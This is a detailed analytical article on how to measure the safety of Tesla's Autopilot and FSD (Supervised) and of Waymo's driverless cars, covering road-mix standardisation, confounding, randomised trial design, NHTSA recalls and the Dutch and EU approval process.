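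Tesla's large share of the reports doesn't show that its systems are more dangerous. Tesla says its connected cars notify it of collisions, while other manufacturers mostly learn of one only if a customer tells them or sues, according to a statement quoted in REM's thread on a Cybertruck owners' forum. Tesla's customers probably also drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's. Neither point explains why Tesla redacts the descriptions.

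### A crash with the accelerator fully pressed

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in her front room. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Condon, 2026, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*). Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, replied that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

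The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) are consistent with both accounts. The driver had engaged FSD (Supervised), then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a 30 mph street when it went straight on at a junction where the road ended. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but the evidence so far suggests that the software didn't cause the crash.

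It is less clear how the crash should count. Tesla's rule ignores fault, so the crash belongs in the FSD (Supervised) total if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. If Tesla treats fully pressing the accelerator as taking over, the crash counts only if the driver did so within those five seconds. A car accelerating at 4 m/s² takes about 4.5 seconds to go from 30 to 70 mph, so the override could have begun either less or more than five seconds before impact.

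Leaving this crash out would bias the comparison, even though counting it seems unfair to the software. Drivers of hand-driven Teslas also press the accelerator when they shouldn't, and those crashes stay in the hand-driven total. Removing one crash out of 830 hardly changes the rate, but a company could change it a lot by removing every crash it blamed on the driver.

In this case, investigators recovered the car's data and published their findings, which is uncommon. Condon reports that NHTSA has opened 46 special crash investigations into Tesla's driver assistance in the past decade, a small number compared with the nearly 4,000 reports.

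### Tesla's defence and the senators' questions

Tesla bases its case mainly on a comparison with its own hand-driven cars, which it calls the "most direct and statistically valid" one because both groups use the same data systems. The same definition of a major collision therefore applies to both, and there is little difference in the cars' ages. In its European evidence, Tesla also makes this comparison separately for each class of road. It treats the US average only as supporting evidence.

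Tesla also says that it kept adjustments to a minimum to avoid introducing bias, and that the remaining limitations could make the US average too high or too low. One limitation is that some crashes go unreported. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Crashes that need a tow truck are more likely to be reported, so 32% is probably too high for them. Even correcting for the full 32% would raise the airbag-based ratio only from 2.7 to 3.9, about half the February figure.

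If the comparison within Tesla's fleet is the most valid, Tesla's best estimate in February was 2.4 times safer, without adjusting for who drove the cars or where. Tesla publishes the figures behind that ratio but advertises a much larger one.

On 16 June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they object to the tow-away comparison, the age gap, the five-second window and the reliance on automatic data. These points come from Reuters, Koopman and Tesla's own report, so the letter adds political pressure more than new evidence.

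The senators asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's claims, had requested the underlying data, or had assessed the effects of the five-second window and missing data. They also asked why the agency lets Tesla redact crash details. They want companies to disclose miles driven, the number of vehicles in use, crash severity, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. With that information, outsiders could calculate crash rates. NHTSA describes its crash reporting as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare manufacturers.

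The letter set a deadline of 6 July. NHTSA said it had received the letter and was reviewing it (Kirkham, 2026, *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data*). No public answer to the questions is known. In May, when Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and had taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

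## What is left when like is compared with like?

Hand-driven Teslas are a fairer benchmark than the average American car, but people don't drive them on the same roads or in the same conditions as cars using driver assistance. Standardisation adjusts for the roads by recomputing both groups' crash rates as if they had driven the same mix of roads. This removes most of Autopilot's apparent advantage and about a fifth of FSD (Supervised)'s.

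### Autopilot on the same roads

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) applied the method to 11 of Tesla's quarterly reports, from late 2018 to early 2021. It compared Teslas on Autopilot, which is Level 2, with Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, which Goodall classes as Level 1. (The preprint's abstract mistakenly calls them Level 3 and Level 2, but the published version corrects this.) On average, the crash rate was 43% lower on Autopilot.

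Tesla didn't report which roads the miles were driven on, so Goodall took the road mix from MIT's recordings of Tesla owners. Those owners drove 93% of their Autopilot miles but only 30% of their hand-driven miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which he treated as freeways. He also used the SHRP 2 recordings, in which crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them, and 28% of all miles were on freeways.

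In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 0.239 crashes per million miles. If *r* is its rate on freeways, its rate elsewhere is 2.01*r*, and the two must average out to the published figure:

0.93 × *r* + 0.07 × 2.01*r* = 0.239, which gives *r* = 0.223 on freeways and 0.449 elsewhere

Applying those two rates to the ordinary American mix of roads gives the standardised rate:

0.28 × 0.223 + 0.72 × 0.449 = 0.386

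The same steps barely change the hand-driven rate, because people drove those miles on a nearly ordinary mix already.

| First quarter of 2021, crashes per million miles | Autopilot | By hand, with active safety features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla published them | 0.239 | 0.488 | 0.49 |
| Same mix of roads | 0.386 | 0.495 | 0.78 |
| Same mix of roads, and drivers as old as US drivers | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

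Autopilot's advantage that quarter fell from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters it averaged 10%, and in two of them, both in 2019, Autopilot did worse than manual driving.

The last row shows the separate effect of age. A survey of 424 Tesla owners found that 0.7% were under 25, against 12% of licensed US drivers, and the youngest drivers have by far the highest crash rate. Weighting each age group's relative crash rate by its share of drivers gives 0.92 for Tesla owners and 1.02 for US drivers, so Tesla's crash rates would be about 11% higher (1.02 ÷ 0.92) if its owners matched the population. Goodall had to assume that the same people drive with and without Autopilot, so the correction raises both rates by the same percentage and doesn't change the ratio between them. The correction does matter when comparing Teslas with the general public.

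The 10% is much less certain than it looks because it depends on the figure of 2.01. Goodall got that figure from crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to police, the closest match he could find to Tesla's definition. SHRP 2 crashes with an airbag deployment were slightly more frequent on freeways, and using them would leave Autopilot's advantage at 47%, but there were only about nine such crashes. In Tesla's own data for 2025, hand-driven Teslas had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it. With that figure, Autopilot would come out 15% to 35% worse than hand driving, depending on which estimate of the hand-driven road mix is used. The Tesla figure comes from the right cars and nearly the right kind of crash, though from several years later, so Autopilot's safety benefit in those earlier years could have been zero or negative.

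### FSD (Supervised) on the same roads

For FSD (Supervised), Tesla publishes miles and collisions for each of four road classes, so the comparison doesn't need a ratio from another study. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. Its last column multiplies the system's collision rate on each road class by the miles driven manually there, to estimate how many collisions would have occurred if cars using the system had driven those miles.

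| Road class | Miles by hand (millions) | Major collisions | Rate | Miles with FSD (millions) | Major collisions | Rate | Expected with FSD over the hand-driven miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 11,409 | 2,430 | 0.213 | 1,206 | 142 | 0.118 | 1,343 |
| Arterial | 2,511 | 1,153 | 0.459 | 201 | 29 | 0.144 | 362 |
| Urban collector | 8,258 | 6,275 | 0.760 | 423 | 162 | 0.383 | 3,166 |
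| Local | 2,812 | 2,810 | 0.999 | 82 | 49 | 0.597 | 1,678 |
| All | 24,990 | 12,668 | 0.507 | 1,912 | 382 | 0.200 | 6,549 |

Crude ratio: 0.200 ÷ 0.507 = 0.39

Standardised ratio: 6,549 ÷ 12,668 = 0.52

On the same mix of roads, cars using the system had 48% fewer major collisions per mile than hand-driven Teslas, compared with 61% fewer before the adjustment. The adjusted ratio is 0.52, with a range of about 0.46 to 0.58 allowing for chance. Applying the hand-driven rates to the system's miles instead gives 752 expected major collisions against the 382 that happened, a ratio of 0.51. For minor collisions, the ratio is 0.39 before the adjustment and 0.48 after it.

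So a "2.5 times safer" comparison becomes about 1.9 times safer. That gap is still large, and it is much more reliable than Autopilot's because it doesn't depend on an assumed difference between roads.

### What four road classes leave out

Tesla says it cannot control across the fleet for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting, or difficult situations such as unprotected turns, merges in heavy traffic and construction zones. It says these factors could affect where and when people switch the system on, and that readers should treat the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

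Location may also explain some of the advantage of FSD (Supervised), if owners in safer regions use it more. European owners driving Teslas by hand had 0.117 major collisions per million highway miles, 45% fewer than North American owners driving by hand. That gap is as large as the one between FSD (Supervised) and hand driving on North American highways. Differences within North America are probably smaller, but the freeway injury rates that Scanlon and colleagues calculated for Atlanta and Phoenix differ by a factor of 3.5.

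The cars differ as well. Tesla counts the system's collisions only in cars with Hardware 4, its newer driving computer, while the hand-driven group includes Teslas of any age with active safety features. Tesla has published a closer comparison for lane changes, in which both groups are Hardware 4 cars whose owners have turned the FSD option on. Repeating the whole collision study with that restriction would remove one doubt and take little work, since Tesla already has the data.

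Drivers also decide when to take over, which biases the comparison in two ways. If someone takes the wheel when snow starts to fall, the hard miles and any crashes on them count as hand-driven. Tesla's five-second rule can also attribute some of the software's mistakes to the hand-driven group.

The quarterly figures contain a hint of the first effect. Hand-driven Teslas had 0.31 major collisions per million highway miles in early 2024 and 0.18 in the spring, while the rate for cars using the system rose from 0.04 to 0.11. In 2025 the hand-driven rate again fell, from 0.24 to 0.19, and the system's rose from 0.09 to 0.12. If the system's advantage were constant, chance would produce a winter gap like that in about one year in 20, but it appeared in both years. People taking the wheel on icy highways would explain it. The software might instead be unusually good in winter, though that seems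 less likely. Leaving out the first quarter of 2025 raises the highway ratio from 0.55 to 0.61, so this kind of selection may account for some of the benefit, but far from all of it. The pattern doesn't appear on urban collector roads, where most collisions happen.

The second effect would eliminate the standardised gap if about 350 of the 12,668 collisions counted as hand-driven, fewer than 3%, should have been attributed to the system. That would require nearly half of the system's true collisions to have happened more than five seconds after a takeover. The federal crash files, which use a 30-second window, show no sign of that many.

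### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Suppose some condition, say bad weather, multiplies the crash rate by *m*. If it applies to a share *h* of hand-driven miles and a share *s* of miles with the system on, it makes hand driving look worse by a factor of:

(1 + (*m* − 1) × *h*) ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *s*)

To explain the whole difference, this factor would have to reach 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.93.

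| Effect of the condition on the crash rate | Share of hand-driven miles needed, if it never applies with the system on | Share needed, if it applies to 5% of miles with the system on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 93% | impossible |
| 3 times | 47% | 56% |
| 5 times | 23% | 33% |
| 10 times | 10% | 20% |

Epidemiologists summarise such a table in one number, the E-value, which is 3.3 here. To explain the whole difference in crash rates, a single hidden factor would have to raise the crash rate 3.3-fold and also be 3.3 times as common in hand-driven miles. A factor weaker on one of these measures would have to be stronger on the other.

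Few factors come close to explaining the remaining difference. Drunk driving multiplies a driver's crash risk by far more than this, but it is so rare that excluding it lowered Goodall's SHRP 2 crash rate by only 0.5%. Age also explains little. Even if nobody under 25 or over 74 used the system, Goodall's age figures imply that hand-driven Teslas would crash only about 10% more often for that reason, which would move the ratio from 0.52 to 0.57.

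Several modest factors pointing the same way are a more serious possibility, because they multiply. If age and takeovers each made hand driving look 10% worse, and weather and time of day 25% each:

1.10 × 1.10 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.89

That would nearly eliminate the system's advantage. Nobody has measured those percentages for Tesla's fleet, and some factors could work the other way, for instance if people switch the system on when they are tired or in unfamiliar places. The data show that road mix is not the full explanation and that no other single cause is likely to be. The true benefit of the supervised system could be anywhere from small to somewhat larger than 48%, though a real benefit below 48% seems most likely.

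### Cars that have the system and cars that don't

Researchers can avoid the problem of when people switch a system on by comparing cars that have it with similar cars that lack it, and counting every crash on every mile, whether or not the system was on. A crash ten seconds or ten minutes after a takeover then counts against the equipped car. So does any crash that happens because the system has made its owner worse at driving by hand.

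*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, linked police crash reports from 17 states to the equipment on individual Nissan Rogues (model years 2017–2019) and BMWs (2013–2017), and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex. Some of the cars had partial automation (Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or BMW's Driving Assistant Plus). Others had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. Because partial automation is meant for freeways, Cicchino counted the two kinds of crash it might prevent there, rear-end collisions and unintended lane departures.

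Partial automation seemed at first to make the Rogue safer. On freeways, Rogues with it had about a quarter fewer of both kinds of crash than Rogues with only crash avoidance. Cicchino then ran the same analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system and it mostly can't steer unless it is following another car.

| Partial automation against crash avoidance alone | Rate ratio on freeways (95% interval) | Rate ratio on roads of 35 mph or less |
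|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departures | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW, lane departures | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

The advantage was at least as large where the system was mostly off, so the system probably didn't cause it. Lane departures also fell more in the dark than in daylight, which suggests that better headlights on the more expensive cars explain part of the advantage. Buyers of an optional package may also drive differently. Cicchino concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes, and advised treating it as a convenience feature.

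Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the IIHS's sister organisation, published studies of the same models in 2021, which Cicchino summarises. Rogues with AEB had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMWs with AEB had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, but adding Driving Assistant Plus brought no further reduction. The gain from cruise control is also doubtful, because BMWs that had it also had a better AEB system, which used a camera as well as radar and on some models worked at higher speeds.

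These studies don't show that partial automation is useless. An equipped car spends much of its time with the system off, which dilutes any benefit. Volvo drivers in one study had theirs on for only 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the version. Suppose a system halves crashes while it is on, and drivers use it for 20% of freeway miles:

0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 1 = 0.90

The equipped cars would have 10% fewer freeway crashes. The BMW result of 0.89 is compatible with that, but also with no effect or a small increase. Partial use also casts more doubt on the Rogue's result. Its freeway crash rate fell by about 25%, but at 20% use, even a system that prevented every crash while it was on could lower the rate by only 20%.

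The two designs measure different things. Comparing equipped cars with unequipped ones estimates how having the system affects crashes, including the effects of how much people use it and how they misuse it, which is what an insurer or regulator would want to know. Comparing miles with the system on and off estimates how risky those miles are, which is closer to what an owner wants to know before turning it on. The weakness of this second design is that owners choose which miles to drive with the system on. If both designs gave similar results for the same product, each would make up for the other's main flaw.

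The IIHS and HLDI studies covered early systems that mainly held a lane and a following distance on freeways, whereas FSD (Supervised) also drives in cities, where far more crashes happen. It therefore has more crashes to prevent and more ways to go wrong. Cicchino calculated that only 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 happened on interstates and were of kinds those early systems could have helped with. Tesla could run the equipped-car comparison by counting all collisions, whether or not FSD was on, in cars whose owners pay for FSD and in otherwise similar cars whose owners don't.

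### Waymo's matched benchmarks

Driverless taxis avoid two of these problems, since no driver chooses when to switch the software on and nobody takes over before a crash. The difficulty is instead in measuring human crash rates, because a taxi company has no hand-driven fleet of its own and must build a benchmark from police records.

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes. The benchmark counts crashed passenger vehicles in the cities where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts injury crashes for the 32% that NHTSA estimates people don't report to police.

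Those choices follow the RAVE checklist (for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which a group of academics, developers and insurance researchers wrote as a guide to such studies. Under the checklist, as Scanlon and colleagues describe it, researchers should count crashed vehicles in both groups, match the severity and reporting of crashes, and account for differences in where and how the two groups drive. They should also analyse the data in several ways and be open enough about their work that others can repeat it. Tesla's comparison within its own fleet meets some of these requirements better than Waymo's does because it measures both groups the same way, but it does worse on driving conditions because it matches only road class and period.

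The figure of 68% fewer crashes comes from an independent IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers cut 1,692 federal crash reports on driverless and test vehicles down to 736 distinct crashes on public roads with the software driving. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police. Only 22% of the crashes met, or possibly met, that standard.

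Their 68% compares Waymo's overall rate with the human rate over four urban areas combined, although Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and people drove nearly as many miles in Los Angeles as in Phoenix. Standardising by city checks whether that matters:

| City, 2021–2024 | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Human crashes per million miles | Expected at the human rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
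| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 4.63 | 131 | 0.24 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 2.40 | 38 | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 4.01 | 21 | 0.29 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.48 | 2 | 1.04 |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | | 192 | 0.33 |

Adjusting for the mix of cities changes the result only from 68% fewer crashes to 67% fewer. Nobody could have known the effect would be this small in this case without doing the calculation.

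Even within one city, the result depends on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the IIHS figure to 1.87, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and 64% below the corrected IIHS one. Waymo's reweighting is reasonable because dense streets have more crashes, but the 90% figure depends on it.

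Driverless cars have lower injury figures partly because some of them are empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody in it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across all operators of automated driving systems (ADS) that report to NHTSA. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. When the driverless car had someone aboard, the share was 44%, which narrows the gap to 22 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Correcting for them makes sense when comparing how well the software drives, but not when counting how many people get hurt, because empty cars do expose fewer people to injury.

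Jang also found that many descriptions leave out facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. A language model applying rules similar to the IIHS's judged 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment not worth reporting to police, because the text never mentioned the airbag. The IIHS researchers counted every crash with a recorded airbag deployment, but they may have missed other crashes because the descriptions left out relevant facts. On the same kind of sample, Jang's rules judged 27% of crashes worth reporting, compared with 22% for the IIHS. If Waymo's count rose by the same proportion, its ratio would increase from 0.32 to about 0.39, which is still a large advantage.

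A more general limit is that the company holds the best data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Waymo comparisons were possible only with the operator's own mileage data, and that the operator has an interest in the result. It recommends open methods and independent replication where feasible. Waymo lists which federal crash reports it counts, so outsiders can check its crash count, but they still have to trust its mileage figures.

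### What a randomised trial would look like

Matching can account only for measured differences. Random assignment also balances unmeasured ones, on average, which is why medical researchers rely on it. Tesla could run a randomized trial more easily than most companies, because it can switch the feature on remotely and its cars already record collisions.

The simplest randomized trial would take owners who don't have FSD (Supervised), offer it free for a year to a randomly chosen half, and count every collision in both groups, whether the driver or the system was in control. Analysts would keep each car in its original group even if its owner never used the offer or bought the system anyway. Snowstorms, teenage drivers and bad junctions would then affect both groups about equally, and a crash after a driver took over from the system would still count toward the car's original group.

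The number of cars needed depends on how much owners use the system. Suppose it halves collisions while it is on, as the standardised figures suggest, and owners use it for 40% of their miles. The offer would then lower a car's overall rate by 20%. Hand-driven Teslas have 2.05 major and minor collisions per million miles, so the other group should have 1.64. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at 95% confidence, each group would need:

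7.84 × (2.05 + 1.64) ÷ (2.05 − 1.64)² = 172 million miles

At 12,000 miles a year, that is about 14,300 cars in each group for one year. A trial that counted only major collisions would need about 58,000 cars in each group. Tesla's hand-driven fleet in North America covers about as many miles as 2.5 million such cars would, so even the larger trial would involve fewer than one car in 20.

Dividing the overall reduction by the share of miles driven with the system on gives an estimate of the effect during use, which is 20% ÷ 40% = 50% in this example. This assumes that being offered the system doesn't change how people drive by hand. If supervising the system worsens their manual driving, the overall figure would include that harm, but the division would wrongly attribute it to the miles driven with the system on.

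A trial would have limits, because people who accept a free year may supervise differently from enthusiasts who paid, and software updates during the year would make it unclear which version the result describes. Tesla could run a cheaper experiment with the updates themselves, since some owners already receive new releases before others. If Tesla chose the early group at random, the cars still running the old version would serve as a comparison group, and a release that made driving worse would show up in the comparison.

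## How do regulators combine driving tests with crash records?

Regulators have had no randomised trial of driver assistance, so they must rely on crash records and observed driving, both of which are incomplete. Safety engineers call crashes a lagging measure, because they can be counted only after harm has happened, and driving behaviour a leading measure, because it can reveal a danger beforehand. How regulators weigh the two depends partly on when they must decide. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks them once they are on the road, as RDW explains, while European authorities must approve a system before anyone can use it.

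### Recalls for a specific behaviour

NHTSA can seek a recall when a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, without showing that the vehicle crashes more often than others. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their Full Self-Driving software could roll through stop signs, as many human drivers do. Tesla knew of no crashes that resulted.

The 2023 Autopilot recall followed an investigation that NHTSA opened in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. NHTSA identified 467 relevant crashes, including 211 in which the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In the recall, Tesla updated the software on about 2 million cars to detect inattention better and warn the driver. NHTSA's concern was that the system let drivers stop watching. That would be a defect even if cars on Autopilot crashed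 less often per mile than cars driven by hand, so the recall didn't depend on a crash rate.

Three investigations have followed. The case counts come from NHTSA, Reuters and a 2026 report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*.

| Investigation | Opened | Cases at the start | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | 20 crashes in updated cars | Open |
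| FSD in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility | October 2024 | 4 crashes, 2.4 million cars covered | Open, with at least 9 incidents, one of them fatal |
| FSD running red lights or entering the wrong lane | October 2025 | 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured, 2.88 million cars covered | Open, with dozens of cases |

Twenty crashes can show that drivers were still able to stop paying attention, but not whether the recall lowered the crash rate, which would require comparing crashes per mile before and after it. Owners had to opt in to part of the fix, and drivers could easily reverse it. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 clips are a good reason to test how soon the monitor responds, though they don't show how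 often drivers fall asleep.

The red-light cases show why a crash rate can't replace this kind of investigation. In the 12 months behind its February 2026 figures, Tesla counted 830 major collisions with FSD (Supervised). Suppose that all 14 crashes in the red-light investigation were major and happened in those months:

14 ÷ 830 = 1.7%

Preventing all of these collisions would have lowered the collision rate by less than 2%. A dangerous habit can therefore barely affect the overall rate, especially while supervising drivers catch most of the errors.

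NHTSA also examines individual crashes. Its special crash investigations unit handles more than 100 cases a year, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). One of them is the Texas crash in which the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. A crash like that may not be evidence of a software defect even if the software was switched on, so defect investigators look for a pattern across crashes.

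### The Dutch approval

FSD (Supervised) doesn't comply with UN Regulation 171, which sets the rules for driver assistance in Europe. Tesla therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets a member state approve new technology that the existing rules don't accommodate. The manufacturer has to show that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. The approval is provisional and covers only the country that grants it, although other members can recognise it while the EU decides.

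Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes without asking the driver to hold the wheel, on highways and on other roads, as long as it can monitor the driver visually. Another lets it start manoeuvres even if it has just warned the driver about inattention. The last two let it corner harder than the regulation allows and exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic.

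The exemption for inattentive drivers shows how hard it is to match evidence to a rule. Tesla supports the exemption with low collision rates across all lane changes and the finding that a warning came shortly before only 2.5% of them. But the most relevant evidence is what happened in that 2.5%, about 12.8 million of the 513 million lane changes. At Tesla's highway rate of 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, those lane changes would produce about 0.6 collisions, too few to reveal even a large increase. AEB activations after a warning would be common enough to compare, though they are an imperfect surrogate for collisions.

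RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026. Electrek (2026) lists the evidence as more than 1.6 million km on EU roads, 13,000 ride-alongs with customers, 4,500 track scenarios and documents covering over 400 requirements. RDW says its own testing took more than 3,000 hours over 18 months, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from Tesla's test cars in Europe with data from recent Teslas without FSD.

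RDW can't have based its decision on crash counts, because Tesla's 793,000 collision-free test miles were too few to show a difference from hand driving. It presumably relied much more on the tests, surrogate measures and driver monitoring, which is consistent with its stated reason. In April RDW wrote that strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June that it was "at least as safe". The June wording is weaker but closer to what Article 39 requires. Neither statement is a finding that the system is safer than a human driver, because both compare it with other driver assistance.

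Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given the Dutch and Swedish authorities its own published safety statistics, which ten of the 11 researchers Reuters consulted called misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW, the Dutch regulator, denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*).

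The researchers and RDW could both be right. Tesla's advertised multiples are misleading, but RDW compared European Teslas with one another, so it didn't need them. Outsiders can't easily check how much RDW relied on the multiples, because Tesla asked it to keep the safety file sealed and RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it can release. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked RDW to publish evidence of a benefit beyond the automatic braking and emergency lane keeping that EU cars must already have. Tesla's later customer figures provide some of that evidence, with 12 collisions against 49 expected at the hand-driven rate, though drivers chose when to use the system.

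RDW also made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, but monthly collision counts will be slow to reveal a problem. Dutch customers drove about 8 million miles a month with the system in the spring. At the later European rate of 0.19 collisions per million miles, that mileage would produce about 1.5 collisions a month. If an update doubled that rate, only about one month in three would have four or more collisions. RDW would probably see a problem sooner in surrogate measures, driver complaints and its own retests.

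### 230,000 tests in six cities

Tesla also tested the system on fixed routes in six European cities. It counted each encounter with a chosen road feature, such as a traffic light or crosswalk, as one test. It reports more than 230,000 tests, an overall pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. Repeating the same routes in different weather and light removes much of the confounding that affects customer data.

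| Test | Pass rate | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabouts | 98.9% | 90 |
| Intersections | 99.2% | 125 |
| Crosswalks | 99.7% | 330 |
| Yielding to cyclists | 99.9% | 1,000 |

A failure rate of one in 90 could be a minor or a serious problem, depending on what the failures were. In June, RDW counted nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system. If each went through four roundabouts a day with it switched on, they would make 160,000 passes and fail nearly 1,800 times a day. If the failures were late indicator signals or needless stops, they would annoy other drivers but seldom endanger them. If one failure in 1,000 would have caused a collision without the supervisor, supervisors would have to prevent nearly two collisions a day. A pass rate counts both kinds of failure the same, so the severity of each failure matters as much as the count.

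Tesla reported no safety-critical events in its tests, which is useful evidence about severity. By the rule of three, the rate is below about one in 77,000 tests. Assuming a city route has five of the tested features per mile, the tests covered about 46,000 miles, and the upper bound is one safety-critical event per 15,000 miles. Hand-driven Teslas have a major collision about once in 1.3 million miles on urban collector roads. The tests therefore rule out frequent dangerous errors, but the software could still be far worse than a human driver if nobody supervised it.

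The tests are also not fully independent of one another. Thousands of passes through the same roundabouts show how the software handles those roundabouts, but they are much weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones. Reuters reported that Tesla staff trained the software intensively on particular streets before its robotaxi launch in Austin. There is no evidence that Tesla did the same for the European routes, but if it had, the pass rates would overstate how well the software drives on other streets. RDW's own tests partly guard against this.

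A test can detect only the failures it is designed to measure. The 99.9% result for yielding to cyclists doesn't cover the wrong speed limits that Johanna.be found on Belgian cycle streets. Adding such streets to the routes would be easy, but scoring human drivers on the same routes would be more useful, because without that comparison we can't tell whether 98.9% is better or worse than an ordinary driver's result.

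### From the Netherlands to the EU

Lithuania and Estonia were the first countries to recognise the Dutch approval, in May. In November, Italy became the 12th EU state to allow the system, according to Schock (2026) in *Tesla TAD*. Some authorities made their own checks first. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), wrote in June that it was assessing the system's safety in Finnish conditions, and Finland approved it on 11 November.

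Speeding was a major obstacle to wider approval. Drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which worried Germany, France, Sweden and Croatia, among others. In November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the maximum to 10%. The setting now also returns to zero each time the car starts, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Germany had required the 10% cap and a new product name in return for its support.

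Stopping distance alone justifies the cap. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the old setting allowed 75 km/h and the new one allows 55. With a one-second response and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 52 m to stop from 75 km/h and 32 m from 55. Tesla's evidence that the car seldom drives faster than the traffic around it addresses a different risk, since keeping pace with traffic doesn't shorten the distance the car needs to stop when a child runs out.

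EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted-driving system needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The responsible committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting, and its agenda for 15 December lists a possible vote for the first time (Faisal (2026), *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). France's transport minister refused the system in July but announced on 4 December that France would vote in favour (Loupia (2026), *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE*). France's vote matters because Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population. The European Commission still wants further safety changes before approval, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

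The vote will affect other carmakers too. ETSC explains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that if the EU authorises the exemption, the Commission must propose matching changes to the general rules. ETSC objects that the committee meets in private. The objection is reasonable, because a decision based on one company's evidence could set the standard for companies with weaker driver monitoring.

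### Is a better average enough?

The argument for making crashes the final test is that they reflect everything that affects safety, including the supervising driver's attention and hazards that no tester thought of. Surrogate measures can exaggerate a gain, as Tesla's AEB figures do. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a similar principle in 2017, holding that authorities should license such systems only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, which engineers call a positive risk balance.

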